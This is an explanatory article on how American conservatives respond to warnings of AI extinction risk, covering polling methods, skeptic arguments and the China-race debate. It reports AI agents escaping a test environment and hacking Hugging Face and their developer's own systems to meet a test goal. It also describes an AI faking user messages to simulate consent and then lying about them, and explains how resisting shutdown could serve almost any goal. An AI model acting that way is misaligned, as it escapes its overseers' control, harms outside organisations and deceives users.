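# Conservatives and the warning that AI could end humanity: belief, disbelief and party

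## What the warnings say, and how political attitudes to them are measured

Extinction risk from artificial intelligence (AI) is the chance that AI kills all or nearly all people. Existential risk also includes futures in which people survive but permanently lose control over what happens to them. Few people outside a small circle of researchers and philosophers discussed either until 2023, when some of the scientists behind the technology, and the heads of the companies selling it, began to warn publicly of extinction. American conservatives have responded very differently from one another. Some dismiss the danger as fiction. Others accept that the risk is real but worry more about losing to China, or about what regulators would do with new powers. Some populist and religious conservatives want to ban the most powerful systems before anyone builds them.

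### The statement of May 2023

The best-known warning is the one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk*, which the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit, released on 30 May 2023. It says that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI" should be "a global priority alongside other ...". The signatories include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the scientists who made modern neural networks work, and the heads of three leading AI companies: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. Bill Gates and Ted Lieu, a Democratic congressman from California, also signed. Leaders from Meta did not, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023). The same day, the Los Angeles Times (2023) asked whether the statement was a marketing ploy.

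The sentence contains no probability, date or remedy, so a signatory could want a worldwide ban on advanced AI or just a bigger research budget.

The argument behind the warning is roughly this. Companies train AI systems instead of writing out their behavior line by line, and nobody has a reliable way to make a system's goals match what people want, which researchers call the alignment problem. A superintelligence, meaning an AI system far more capable than people at almost every mental task, might then pursue some other goal, break into computers, gather money and machinery, and prevent anyone from switching it off. People could die because they stood in its way or because it used up what they need to live.

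Researchers disagree widely about how likely this is. In a 2023 survey, 1,321 AI researchers estimated the probability that future AI advances would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. Their median answer was 5%, and a minority with very high estimates raised the mean to 16.2%. The figures appear in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026). Greg Kestin teaches physics at Harvard. Nate Soares, who co-wrote the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which opposes building superintelligence.

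### The alarm of 2026

For three years the warning was mostly about systems that did not yet exist. Then, in July 2026, AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks without a person directing each step) got out of the test environment while OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of its newest models. They reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to meet the goal of the test, according to Geo News' *OpenAI AI models went rogue during testing, triggering 'unprecedented' breach* (2026). Mint's *When AI learns to cheat* reports that independent investigators later counted about 700 agents in the attack. ABC News' *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing* (2026) covers Anthropic's disclosure at the end of July that its own models had done this.

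Nobody was hurt in the Hugging Face attack. The attack is decent evidence that developers can lose control of their current systems, but much weaker evidence about extinction, which would require far more powerful systems.

On 8 September Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years as a researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic. He wrote on X that those who build AI sincerely think it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". He argued that the companies were racing toward self-improving systems that could "hack anything" and "acquire real power and resources" (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). The post passed 150 million views within two days (Forlini, 2026). Two senior colleagues backed him publicly, according to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026). Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance of AI killing everyone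 within the next decade at more than 10% and said the company did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. Samuel Marks, another team leader there, said that concern tends to rise with seniority.

Critics replied that the companies exaggerate the danger to raise their own valuations and to invite rules that would shut out smaller competitors (what economists call regulatory capture). The charge fits Coxon poorly. He said in Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he left two months before any of his shares in the company would have vested, so he gave up money by going. The charge is harder to rule out for people who still work there, though they can be both sincere and self-interested, and neither determines whether the warning is correct.

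Four days after the resignation, Anthropic's chief executive called for a slowdown in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). He gave two reasons. AI had begun to speed up the development of its successors, a process known as recursive self-improvement. The Hugging Face attack also made him worry that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable but equally misaligned swarm might be able to take over the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He proposed first placing outside evaluators inside each company, then having companies in democratic countries agree on limits, and then coordination between governments, including authoritarian ones. Altman, Hassabis and Elon Musk endorsed the essay, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic’s Dario Amodei calls for slower AI race*.

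In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) again rejected a pause as infeasible and undesirable, and set out principles for a federal law. Amodei's list of dangers is broader than Coxon's and includes cyberattacks, bioterrorism and economic disruption alongside loss of control. A voter could agree with every proposal in Amodei's two essays and still think that human extinction is a silly thing to worry about, which is one reason why polls on the subject need careful reading.

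### Who counts as a conservative

Pollsters sort people on the right in three different ways, and news reports often use "conservative" for all of them.

Some polls measure ideology by asking respondents to place themselves on a scale that usually runs from very liberal to very conservative. Others ask about party. Some pollsters count only people who call themselves Republicans, while others also ask independents which party they lean toward and add these "leaners" to the party's total, as in the "Rep/Lean Rep" column of Pew Research Center's *Appendix* (2026). Adding leaners makes the group much larger, because so many Americans call themselves independents, and it brings in people with looser ties to the party's leaders. A third method is to ask people how they voted in 2024 and compare Trump voters with Harris voters. This leaves out people who didn't vote, and it depends on respondents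 remembering their vote correctly and being willing to report it.

Conservatives, Republicans and Trump voters overlap heavily, but on AI, the people who belong to one group and not another matter. A software investor with liberal views on abortion might have voted for Trump because he expected fewer rules on technology. He is probably not a conservative, and perhaps not a Republican. A churchgoing Democrat who distrusts Silicon Valley might call herself conservative and have voted for Harris. A poll finding that Trump voters are relaxed about AI would include the investor but not the churchgoer, and a survey of self-described conservatives could get a different result without either being wrong.

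### Belief, policy and salience

The questions also differ. Belief questions cover whether AI could destroy humanity or escape human control. Policy questions cover what should be done, such as whether the government should pause development, regulate it or race China. Salience is how much an issue influences people's votes, and pollsters measure it by asking which issues matter most.

Answers to these questions can seem contradictory when they aren't. Suppose a man thinks there is a 10% chance that AI will kill everyone. He may still oppose an American pause in AI development if he expects Chinese laboratories to build the same systems anyway, at the same risk or a higher one, because the pause would then give up the American lead without making anyone safer. He may also vote on the price of groceries rather than on AI. His neighbor may think talk of extinction is nonsense but still want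 strict licensing of AI companies because she worries about her job or about what chatbots tell her children. A poll of the two would find that only the neighbor, who dismisses the extinction risk, supports regulation.

In March 2026 Kestin and Soares surveyed the audience at a Harvard event about Soares's book, before and after he spoke. They asked for the probability of extinction or severe disempowerment, and separately whether people agreed with the 2023 statement. Before the talk, 43% of the 89 people who answered both times gave a probability below 40%, yet 93% agreed that the risk should be a global priority. At least a third therefore thought the catastrophe less likely than not and still ranked it with pandemics and nuclear war. That is reasonable, just as most homeowners insure their houses though few expect them to burn down. So agreement with the 2023 statement is a poor measure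 of how many people expect AI to kill them.

In an October 2026 poll by the AP-NORC Center, a partnership between the Associated Press and the University of Chicago, 64% of Americans said AI is developing "too fast" (Bull, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*). This question measures unease about speed, but not what people fear or which law, if any, they would support.

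Surveys need separate questions about salience because people can hold a firm opinion and never vote on it. *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm* (Saad, 2026) reports that the economy, healthcare and the war with Iran ranked highest when Gallup asked about voting priorities just before the November 2026 midterm elections. Democrats attached more importance than Republicans to most issues on the list, so if they also rate AI as more important, part of that difference may have nothing to do with AI.

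### How much a party gap in a poll can show

A party gap is the difference in percentage points between Republicans and Democrats, or between Trump and Harris voters, on the same question. Newspapers usually print the margin of error for the whole sample, which understates the uncertainty in a comparison between parties.

For a simple random sample of *n* people, the 95% margin of error is at most about 98/√*n* percentage points, or 3.1 points for 1,000 respondents. If 350 of them are Republicans, the margin for Republicans alone is 5.2 points. The margin for the gap between parties is larger because both parties' figures have sampling error. With 350 Republicans and 350 Democrats, it is about 7.4 points, so a five-point gap could easily be chance. Showing that the gap has grown between two polls of this size requires a change of more than 10 points. Pollsters also weight their data to match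 the population, which usually widens these margins somewhat.

Random error can be calculated, but the choice of whom to ask can matter far more. The 2023 statement is an unusually clear example because pollsters have put the same sentence to very different people. In July 2023, 70% of 1,001 American voters agreed with it. In a 2024 survey of 273 Harvard undergraduates, about 40% did. Among people who came to hear Soares speak, 93% agreed before he began. Sampling does not explain all of these differences, since AI improved between the surveys, but people who choose to attend a talk on human extinction are not a representative sample of the country.

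Online polls have a milder version of this problem. Gallup, Pew and AP-NORC generally recruit people at random from addresses or phone numbers. Many other firms, including YouGov, use volunteers who sign up to take surveys, then weight the answers so that the sample matches the population on traits such as age, education and past vote. This often works well, but less so if volunteers differ from everyone else in a way the weights miss. Interest in technology may be one such difference. Some paid respondents also click through without reading, which can inflate agreement with unusual claims.

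The wording of a question also affects the answers. More people will agree that AI "could" end humanity than that it will. Kestin and Soares adapted their probability question from the 2023 survey of researchers but told people to assume that companies would develop AI largely unimpeded, which they acknowledge may have raised the estimates. Mentioning China or quoting a company head in a policy question can also shift answers, possibly by different amounts for Republicans and Democrats.

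It therefore helps to know who paid for a poll. The 2023 poll with the 70% result was a YouGov survey for the AI Policy Institute, a group that campaigns for government action on AI risk. Technology companies and their allies commission polls too. A sponsor can influence what the public sees without falsifying anything, by choosing the questions and their wording and publishing only the answers it likes. The sensible response is to name the sponsor and check whether pollsters with no stake in the outcome find something similar.

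### Party and fiction

An issue is partisan when party membership predicts a person's view and party leaders take opposed sides. By September 2026, the leaders seemed to be starting to take opposed sides on AI risk. *Washington's AI paralysis* (Basu, 2026) reports that President Trump dismissed the new warnings as coming from "negative forces" that were "bringing up things that won't happen", while Democrats in Congress called for urgent action. But Mike Rogers, a Trump ally and the Republican nominee for the Senate in Michigan, said Amodei's essay had convinced him that AI development must slow down.

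Even a large party gap among voters on AI safety could be a lasting disagreement or could partly reflect who is president. In May 2024, with Joe Biden in office, 80% of Republicans and Republican leaners told Pew Research Center that inflation was a very big problem, compared with 46% of Democrats and Democratic leaners. By April 2026, with Trump in office, the figures were 55% and 74%, so much of that gap seems to have depended on who was president. On illegal immigration, Republicans were more worried in November 2016 (67% to 25%), in April 2026 (60% to 17%) and in every survey between.

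The other dispute is over whether conservatives who doubt the danger do so because it sounds like science fiction. Supporters of the warnings often suspect that people reject them for this reason. Trump's remark about things that won't happen is consistent with that explanation, but it is equally consistent with believing that companies are hyping their products or trusting engineers to fix the problem. Evidence that answers one of these objections may not address the others.

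## The view that AI extinction is a Hollywood fantasy

On 13 September 2026, the day after Amodei called for a slowdown, reporters at Donald Trump's golf course in Doonbeg, Ireland, asked the president whether the AI industry should slow down or face more regulation. He replied that "very negative forces" were "bringing up things that won't happen". He also said "We could put guardrails", without saying which, according to The Straits Times' *Trump says ‘very negative forces’ raising exaggerated concerns over AI* (2026). WYSO's *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown* (2026) notes that he did not explain who the negative forces were. Basu found the phrase puzzling because the heads of the leading American laboratories were by then asking for restraint themselves.

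Trump was blunter the next day. In posts that the left-leaning site Truthout quotes in *Describing Himself as a “Hoax Buster,” Trump Dismisses Legitimate AI Concerns*, he called "AI taking over the World, destroying Humanity" a hoax, like the Russia investigation and his two impeachments. He also mocked the idea that "Robots will be marching into our Cities", but he had added the robots himself. Coxon had written about systems that could hack anything, and Amodei about a swarm of agents taking over the internet.

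House Speaker Mike Johnson then tried to explain the word "hoax" to reporters. "We've all seen this movie before", he said, meaning a media frenzy over an invented catastrophe, and the president's point was that "you're not all going to be dead in 10 years". That is a much narrower claim than Trump's, because it doesn't rule out extinction after that. Hagstrom (2026) reports in *Trump responds to rising AI safety concerns* that Trump also told reporters AI would bring "more good than bad", which someone could believe while still expecting a good deal of harm.

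### Impossible, remote, or the wrong risk

People who call AI extinction a fantasy may mean that it cannot happen, that it is too remote to act on now, or that AI has real dangers and this isn't one of them.

"Things that won't happen" is a claim of impossibility, or close to it. James A. Lewis of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a nonpartisan Washington think tank, made a similar claim in *AI and Rumors of Impending Doom*, an essay from around 2023 that called the existential threat "nonsense with no basis in fact". Such claims often rest on weaker ones. Mind Matters' *AI Is Not Nearly Smart Enough to Morph Into the Terminator* (2020) presents the views of Robert J. Marks, a professor of computer engineering, and its title describes the machines of 2020. To conclude that AI will never be smart enough, a skeptic needs a reason why no future machine could be.

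Steven Greenhut of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, put the word "yet" in his headline, *Terminators aren’t coming for us yet, so chill over AI* (2026). The syndicated conservative columnist Rich Lowry takes a similar position in The Patriot Post's *Will AI Destroy Humanity?* (2026). He grants that people will have to protect nuclear weapons and biological laboratories from AI-enabled attacks, but places that task "in a world years from now".

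The best-known Republican to say that the real risks lie elsewhere is Jay Obernolte, a California congressman with a graduate degree in AI and a career in software. A Press Herald profile says he has made the point "many times". In *Digital data guardrails are the first step in regulating AI*, Obernolte (2023) blamed films, sensational news and "our own worst imaginations" for the picture of "evil robots with red laser eyes rising to take over the world", but called the real risks "far more abstract, but still equally concerning". In 2024, while leading a House task force on AI, he described a risk that does keep him up at night: AI could piece together supposedly anonymous personal data, build models of how people behave, and use them to sway public opinion, according to *Obernolte Discusses the Future of Artificial Intelligence* from the Ripon Society, a Republican policy group.

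Others on the right share the view but worry about different things. The Blaze's *The Terminator creator warns AI reality is scarier than sci-fi* describes the threat as AI systems that quietly decide who gets credit or whom the police watch, with little oversight. The position is not limited to conservatives. In *La apuesta de Trump por la IA inquieta a estadounidenses*, Golding reports that Vishal Misra, a vice dean at Columbia University's engineering school, says some extinction claims are exaggerated and attention has gone to the wrong problem. Some critics on the left call talk of extinction a distraction for similar reasons.

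### The argument in outline

Few skeptics set out their whole case in one place. Put together from their columns, speeches and essays, it goes roughly like this:

1. People have predicted technological catastrophe many times, and the predictions failed.
2. The AI version needs machines with motives of their own, and nobody has shown that such machines exist.
3. Films supply the vivid picture that the evidence does not.
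4. Those who give the warnings gain attention, money or favorable rules.
5. So the burden of proof is on them, and until they meet it nobody else needs to act.

### The record of failed panics

Lewis lists the most failed predictions of catastrophe. In 1964 the New Republic announced an age of famine, but an age of obesity followed. Writers in the early 1970s thought the planet could not sustain 4 billion people, but it now has 8 billion. He also lists peak oil and the energy crisis, among others. *Will AI Kill Us All?*, in The American Conservative, makes the same argument through the writer's memories of hiding under a school desk from Soviet missiles, then of nuclear winter, and then of a predicted climate catastrophe whose date kept moving back.

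Free-market policy writers call an intense public, political and academic reaction to a new technology a "technopanic". *The AI Technopanic and Its Effects* (Weiss-Blatt, Thierer and Barkley, 2024) applies the term to the AI alarm of 2023 and 2024. The law article *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) traces a cycle of wonder, fear and legislation from the printing press and the elevator to ChatGPT. It concludes that technological forecasts are so unreliable that the law should not chase the technology.

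Past false alarms are a good reason to be more skeptical of the next warning. Suppose, for illustration, that 20 out of 20 warnings of global catastrophe have failed. Laplace's rule of succession, a standard formula for estimating the chance of something that has never happened, puts the probability that the next warning is right at (0 + 1)/(20 + 2), or about 4.5%. With 100 failures out of 100, the figure is about 1%. The formula treats all warnings as alike and starts from even odds that a warning is right, which a skeptic may fairly call generous to the alarmists. Still, 4.5% is close to the median answer of 5% in the 2023 survey of AI researchers. A long run of failures justifies a low estimate, but it doesn't show that the catastrophe won't happen.

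The list has other problems. If a prediction of human extinction came true, nobody would be left to add it to the list, so the absence of past extinctions is very weak evidence that such predictions are wrong. Famines do leave survivors, so the failed famine forecasts are better evidence that people over-predict disaster. Another of Lewis's examples is a pundit who said in 2019 that the next pandemic would kill tens of millions. That is an odd choice of false alarm, since Covid-19 killed 7 million people by Lewis's own figure. Lewis also accepts that nuclear war posed an existential threat, which governments reduced by dismantling weapons, so some warnings that look mistaken decades later may have helped prevent the disaster.

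As with AI, but unlike with the famine forecasts, some of the people who raised the alarm in the nuclear case had helped build the technology. The writer in The American Conservative, who began as a skeptic, ends up unwilling to dismiss the new warning "so casually". He says too many people who know more about the subject than he does are worried, and "that means something".

### Machines without motives

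Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist whose firm invests in AI companies, made an early and influential version of the objection on the firm's website, a16z. He wrote that AI is a computer program that people own and control, not killer software that will "spring to life and decide to murder the human race". Obernolte made the same point in an article for the Ripon Society, writing that AI is "fundamentally still just software" and that such systems "can still only do what we tell them to do".

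The warnings depend only on a system that pursues a goal very competently, so pointing out that machines won't wake up and hate people doesn't answer them. Such a system could destroy people without malice, as a construction crew flattens an ant hill. The American Conservative's writer, who got his examples by asking a chatbot, explains this better than many specialists do. In one example, a superintelligent system told to do whatever is necessary to stop humans from making war might seize biological laboratories and end humanity, since war requires people. Gathering resources and resisting shutdown would help a system with almost any assignment, a point that researchers call instrumental convergence.

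Singal's *How To Navigate The Increasingly Unhinged AI-Commentary Cacophony* gives the older textbook example of a machine that maximizes paperclip production and kills people without malice. Consciousness doesn't matter to the argument either. Brookings' *The HAL dilemma* calls it "beside the point" whether Skynet in the Terminator films is conscious or just has a crude program for self-preservation.

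All of this was theory when Andreessen and Obernolte wrote, but the incidents of 2026 partly test it. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face without being told to. Singal adds that they also hacked OpenAI's own infrastructure, and that the company noticed nothing until Hugging Face contacted it. Obernolte's claim that machines "only do what we tell them" still holds in one sense, since the agents were pursuing a goal that engineers had set. But the claim is reassuring only if people can foresee how a machine will carry out its instructions, which they could not do in July.

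Greenhut cites evidence against his own view. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British group, counted 1,664 incidents of lost control in 2026. In one, an AI system inserted fake user messages into a conversation to simulate the user's consent, then told the user that the messages were the user's own. A count like this mixes trivial incidents with serious ones, and deceiving a user is far less serious than killing one. But it does make it hard to maintain that software cannot work against the person using it.

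Skeptics have a stronger case when they ask how AI would kill everyone. Lowry finds it "hard to see the mechanism" by which a hostile superintelligence would do so. It would have to act physically, he argues, such as by launching missiles, building robots or releasing a virus, and if it had no physical reach, people could contain it or shut it down. He also thinks people are unlikely to be foolish enough to give a machine control of nuclear weapons, because films have shown them the danger.

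The replies to these arguments vary in quality. Pulling the plug requires noticing that something is wrong, which OpenAI failed to do in July. It also requires a single plug, and Greenhut concedes that there wasn't one in the films. A system without hands could pay, trick or threaten people into acting for it. The chatbot Greenhut consulted suggested manipulating human beings into destroying one another, a scenario he found "not unbelievable". As for our good sense about weapons, The American Conservative's *Will Conservatives Constrain the Machines?* reports that the Pentagon has proclaimed itself an "AI-FIRST WAR DEPARTMENT". That slogan does not put AI in charge of warheads, but it does not suggest that the films have made the Pentagon cautious either.

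None of these replies shows how a break-in at a software company would lead to the death of eight billion people. Lethal viruses have to be made and spread in the physical world, where experiments fail, shipments arrive late and some people live on remote islands. A skeptic can accept all the facts about July 2026 and still say that the events greatly raised the odds of ruinous cyberattacks but only slightly raised the odds of extinction. That reading of the evidence seems defensible, and it is different from calling the warning a hoax.

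### What the film has to do with it

After President Biden signed his executive order on AI in October 2023, a Fox News opinion piece urged lawmakers to keep the Terminator out of AI policy. It likened fictional and real AI to a teddy bear and a grizzly, which look alike but differ too much in ability for the comparison to be useful. It added that nobody writes laws to guard against the magic in Harry Potter.

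The piece's main evidence was that Biden had watched a *Mission: Impossible* film with a rogue AI as the villain before signing the order. But the aide who told this story said that if Biden "hadn't already been concerned" about AI, the film gave him more to worry about, which leaves open how much the film mattered. The piece also accused Senator Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, of equating fiction with fact because he had told a hearing that the future "is not science fiction or fantasy", though he seems to have been distinguishing the two.

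A more careful version of the complaint comes from legal scholarship. For decades, films and television have shown computers, robots and androids that disobey, malfunction or evolve until they kill people, and social science research suggests that such stories lead audiences to see AI negatively. Legislators acting on that fear could do lasting damage. A pause or moratorium might be hard to lift once the fear had passed, because people tend to favor existing arrangements. A licensing system might stifle innovation and competitiveness. On this argument, policymakers should correct for the influence of science fiction before they settle AI policy.

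If films make people more fearful than the facts warrant, then public fear is weak evidence of danger, and legislators should give it less weight. Experiments would have to show whether films have that effect or instead make people laugh the danger off. But even if public fear is exaggerated, the argument about goals and control is no weaker. Rejecting a claim because of where people got the idea is what logicians call the genetic fallacy. A danger's resemblance to a film is not evidence for or against it, just as films about epidemics did not change the likelihood of Covid-19.

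Butterick, in *Domination*, answered a congressman's version of the "army of evil robots" line by asking why an artificial intelligence would use humanoid soldiers when it could fight by simpler and cheaper methods. He calls the assumption that it would use them the "Skynet fallacy". A robot army is about the least plausible version of the danger, so refuting it does not rule out an engineered virus or a hacked power grid.

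In September 2026 the skeptics were often the ones bringing up *The Terminator*. Lowry's short column mentions Skynet four times. Drezner, in *Why Science Fiction Informs How People Think About Science Facts*, points out that people who take the danger seriously use fiction too. The investor Ian Hogarth, warning in the Financial Times about "God-like AI", drew on *Jurassic Park*. Drezner attributes this to the availability heuristic, the habit of judging an unfamiliar problem by whatever example comes to mind most easily. Very few technologies in history have threatened everyone, so people take their examples from films. If he is right, we can infer little from a reference to *The Terminator* except that the problem is new.

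### Who gains from the warning

Lewis thought companies and commentators had learned to use people's appetite for apocalypse to win attention. Before the 2024 election, The Blaze's *Progressives tend to be tech optimists, but conservatives are wary* accused a "fearmongering crowd" of scaring voters with "science-fiction stories of rogue intelligence" and of wanting regulatory capture. David Sacks, formerly Trump's AI czar, told the heads of the laboratories in September 2026 to slow down if they wished but to "stop pretending the motivation to slow down is purely altruistic". In the post that WYSO quotes, he wrote that they faced enormous product liability if their products enabled "a truly damaging cyberattack".

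Sacks's charge is shrewd, but it weakens the case for the word "hoax", because a company would fear liability for a damaging cyberattack only if it thought its product could enable one. The motive he describes implies a real danger, though a smaller one than extinction.

The New Republic's *Trump Tries to Push AI Conspiracy in Order to Protect His Agenda* quotes a post in which Trump asked when in the history of business the leaders of an industry had called for regulation that could "drive them into oblivion and bankruptcy." He meant that the AI leaders' calls for regulation were suspicious. But if the rules would bankrupt their companies, greed is a poor explanation for asking for them. A skeptic would have to argue that the rules would hurt smaller rivals more, which is possible but depends on the rule.

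Some people who dismiss the warning also have a financial interest in doing so. The New Republic, a left-leaning magazine, reports that Trump's 2026 financial disclosures list millions of dollars in purchases of shares in Nvidia, Microsoft, Oracle and other companies with AI businesses. Andreessen's firm makes money if AI grows quickly. Anyone who rejects Amodei's testimony because he runs an AI company should also reject what Trump and Andreessen say. That leaves the argument itself and a few people like Coxon, who gave up money to make it.

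### Who has to prove what

The writer in The American Conservative thinks people who warn that AI could end humanity must be "much more specific about the dangers they see". "After Fauci, nobody is just ...", he says, referring to the government scientist who became the face of the Covid-19 response.

It is reasonable to ask how AI would end humanity, and the usual answer is not very satisfying. Those who warn of extinction say that nobody can describe in advance how a superintelligence would win, just as a weak chess player can't predict a grandmaster's moves but can predict the result. That may be true, but it makes the claim hard to test, and a skeptic can fairly ask what observation would count against it. One fair way to judge the two sides is by smaller predictions made in advance. Those who warned that AI agents would slip out of their makers' control in pursuit of a goal have done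 better so far than those who said that software does only what we tell it, but they have no evidence yet that anyone has died as a result.

The amount of evidence required should also depend on the precaution it is meant to justify. A precaution is worth its price if it lowers the probability of a disaster by more than the price divided by the size of the loss. Counting only the 340 million or so people in the United States, at $10 million a life, roughly the value federal agencies use, the loss from extinction would be $3.4 quadrillion. A $10 billion program of outside inspections would therefore pay for itself if it cut the chance of extinction by about three in a million. A worldwide ban on advanced AI would cost vastly more and need correspondingly better evidence.

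Skeptics can reasonably answer that, with a large enough possible loss, the same arithmetic would have justified spending heavily on nearly every panic on Lewis's list. A huge possible loss can't replace evidence that the danger is real and that the precaution would reduce it. Greenhut particularly doubts that regulation would help. He writes that legislatures struggle to fix the computers at the Department of Motor Vehicles, so they have no chance of controlling systems that are a mystery "even to their creators". That is a serious objection to regulation but a strange reason to "chill", because the mystery is a large part of what frightens the people giving the warnings.

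Lowry also argues that even if the alarmists are right, nobody could trust China to keep a deal to slow down, so American restraint would still produce Skynet, "only with Chinese characteristics".

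## The view that losing the race is the greater danger

Lowry's last argument applies even if the danger is real, and some of the most powerful people on the right hold a version of it. In May 2025 David Sacks, then the White House AI czar, said that a superintelligence growing beyond human control was among the "legitimate things to worry about". But he complained that companies were hyping such concerns "to a level that there's simply no evidence for", according to Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026), an admiring article on a partisan site. He also fears losing control if a company trains a superintelligence to think of itself as a new species, free to reject its creators' instructions, which he calls "a recipe for Frankenstein".

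People who hold this view allow that AI could end humanity, but they worry more about three other dangers: that China will dominate the technology, that regulation will prevent the growth AI could bring, and that the American government will end up controlling the country's computing.

### Who holds the view

The American Conservative's *How AI Is Splitting the Right* sorts conservatives into three camps. The smallest is the technology right, which includes Sacks and Marc Andreessen. Its investors, founders and officials want companies to build AI fast under few rules. They expect AI to cure diseases and speed up economic growth, so they think delay harms people too. The camp has money, and it has people at the highest levels of government. The magazine names Dean Ball, a former Trump official who now works for OpenAI, as its most eloquent spokesman. Even he writes that the country's future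 feels "harder to predict than ever before, and perhaps more fraught".

National-security conservatives support similar policies because of a different worry. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, took charge of the administration's AI work in October 2026. AFP's *Trump names national intelligence chief* (2026) reports that he told the Wall Street Journal "the risk of not being first is high", because coming second would increase the dangers "particularly from our adversaries". An investor and an intelligence chief may oppose the same rule, the investor because it would slow his companies and the chief because it would slow the country. They can disagree when a company wants to sell something to China.

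### The race with China

If America pauses AI development and China does not, the world may get the same dangerous technology slightly later, under the control of the Chinese Communist Party.

Trump said "Whoever wins AI wins", according to Basu. Sacks wrote on 13 September 2026 that China was "very unlikely to join a global agreement", in a post quoted in Asianet Newsable's *AI Debate*. The same day, House Speaker Mike Johnson told CNN's Jake Tapper that "China will overlap us", according to Murphy's *Mike Johnson Punts on Jake Tapper's AI Regulation Question* (2026). Two days later, Johnson said that a moratorium would mean losing the competitive edge and that AI companies could regulate themselves, according to Reuters' *Johnson says no moratorium on AI, would give China competitive edge* (2026).

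How good the argument is depends on quantities that its supporters rarely state. Take some invented numbers. Say that the chance of extinction is 10% if both countries race, 12% if America pauses alone and 2% if both pause, and let *s* be the chance that China follows an American pause. Counting extinction alone, pausing is safer when

0.02*s* + 0.12(1 − *s*) < 0.10,

which is true whenever *s* is above 20%. Now suppose that Chinese domination would be half as bad as extinction, and that its chance is 60% if America pauses alone but 20% otherwise. The expected loss is then 0.10 + 0.5 × 0.20 = 0.20 from racing, 0.42 from pausing alone and 0.12 from pausing together. On these figures a pause makes sense only if *s* is above 73%. Two people can agree exactly about the risk of extinction and still disagree about a pause, because one of them is more afraid of Beijing.

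If America offered to stop only once inspectors had confirmed that China had stopped, America would lose nothing if China refused. Sacks may well be right that China would refuse, and it might cheat if inspectors could not find hidden data centers, but neither is a reason not to make the offer. Trump said on 29 September that he did not want to work with China's president, Xi Jinping, on governing AI, according to Cybernews' *Trump announces “Super Intelligence Force” to ensure America dominates in AI*.

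People who fear extinction reply that no one wins a race to build a system no one controls, since it hardly matters whose laboratory a superintelligence escapes from. Clayton says being first "will better enable us to address those risks". That may be true, but a lead makes anyone safer only if the leader is willing to give up some of it to reduce the risks. A country that is a year ahead could stop for six months to test its systems and still be first, but it won't do so if it treats every delay as defeat.

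The race argument is also much stronger against a moratorium than against smaller measures. Johnson was rejecting a moratorium, which Amodei had not proposed. Sacks attacked a smaller measure in August 2026, a plan for an industry body that would test models before release. He called it a "DMV for AI", predicted that models would wait in a queue as drivers do at the Department of Motor Vehicles, and pointed out that federal regulators take years to approve new drugs and aircraft. "China's gonna win if we do this", he said. Long queues would hurt, but a company can keep training its next model while the last one waits for approval. A delay in release therefore reduces sales first and slows research only later, if the lost revenue starts to matter.

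Amodei and the laboratory heads who backed his call for a slower pace would lose more than almost anyone if Chinese companies overtook them, and they know better than most politicians how close those companies are. Their willingness to slow down is decent evidence that America could slow down somewhat without losing its lead. It is not evidence that America could safely stop alone, and Amodei's plan doesn't assume that it could.

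### Selling chips to the rival

Training and running advanced AI takes huge numbers of specialized chips, and American companies, above all Nvidia, design the best ones. A government that believed the winner of the race would win everything should want to keep those chips from its rival. Trump's Commerce Department has approved sales to China. Democrats have opened an investigation into the approvals, amid reports that the department also paused a probe into suspected chip smuggling, according to *The 2026 Midterms And AI* (2026), a client briefing from the law firm WilmerHale.

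Defenders of chip sales to China say that Chinese customers who rely on American chips buy less from Chinese chipmakers, and that the revenue pays for the next generation of American designs. That reasoning makes sense for a commercial rivalry lasting decades, but it is hard to reconcile with the claim that a few weeks of safety testing could let China lead for the rest of the century. Jensen Huang, whose company sells the chips, advises the president on AI.

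The American Conservative describes a dispute over chip exports to China that cuts across the right's three camps. A hawk who opposes both the exports and a slowdown is consistent, but an official who approves the exports and then cites China as the reason not to inspect American laboratories has a position that is harder to justify.

### Labs that could slow themselves

Regulatory capture usually works through fixed costs. Suppose a license for an AI model costs $20 million. A company with tens of billions in revenue would barely notice the expense, but a start-up with $10 million in the bank could not afford it. The rule would protect the large company from competition whether or not it protected the public from AI.

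Vice President JD Vance made this argument at an AI summit in Paris in February 2025. He said that restricting AI now would "unfairly benefit incumbents", according to the transcript in Roll Call's *Remarks* (2025). He cited the European Union's privacy law, which he said left small firms with endless compliance costs or the risk of massive fines and led some to block European users.

Andreessen says Biden administration officials told him in meetings that AI would be "a game of two or three big companies working closely with the government", and that he should not fund AI start-ups. In his paraphrase, the government would put the chosen companies in a "cocoon", protecting them from competition and dictating what they did. PJ Media's *The AI 'Pause' Might Not Be What You Think it Is* (2026) retells the story as a reason to distrust Amodei's call for a slowdown, though the writer accepts that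 AI has dangers and that some regulation may be necessary. The article's only evidence of what happened in the meetings is Andreessen's account.

When Sacks invited the laboratories to slow down, he was testing their sincerity. He argued that they needed nobody's permission because they set the pace. He said that demanding their preferred rules first would "look like blackmail", and that if they did not slow down, everyone would know that the warnings were a bid for regulatory capture or "an election-season psyop". The conservative site Townhall took up the challenge the next day in *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff* (Bolt, 2026), and Johnson repeated the argument.

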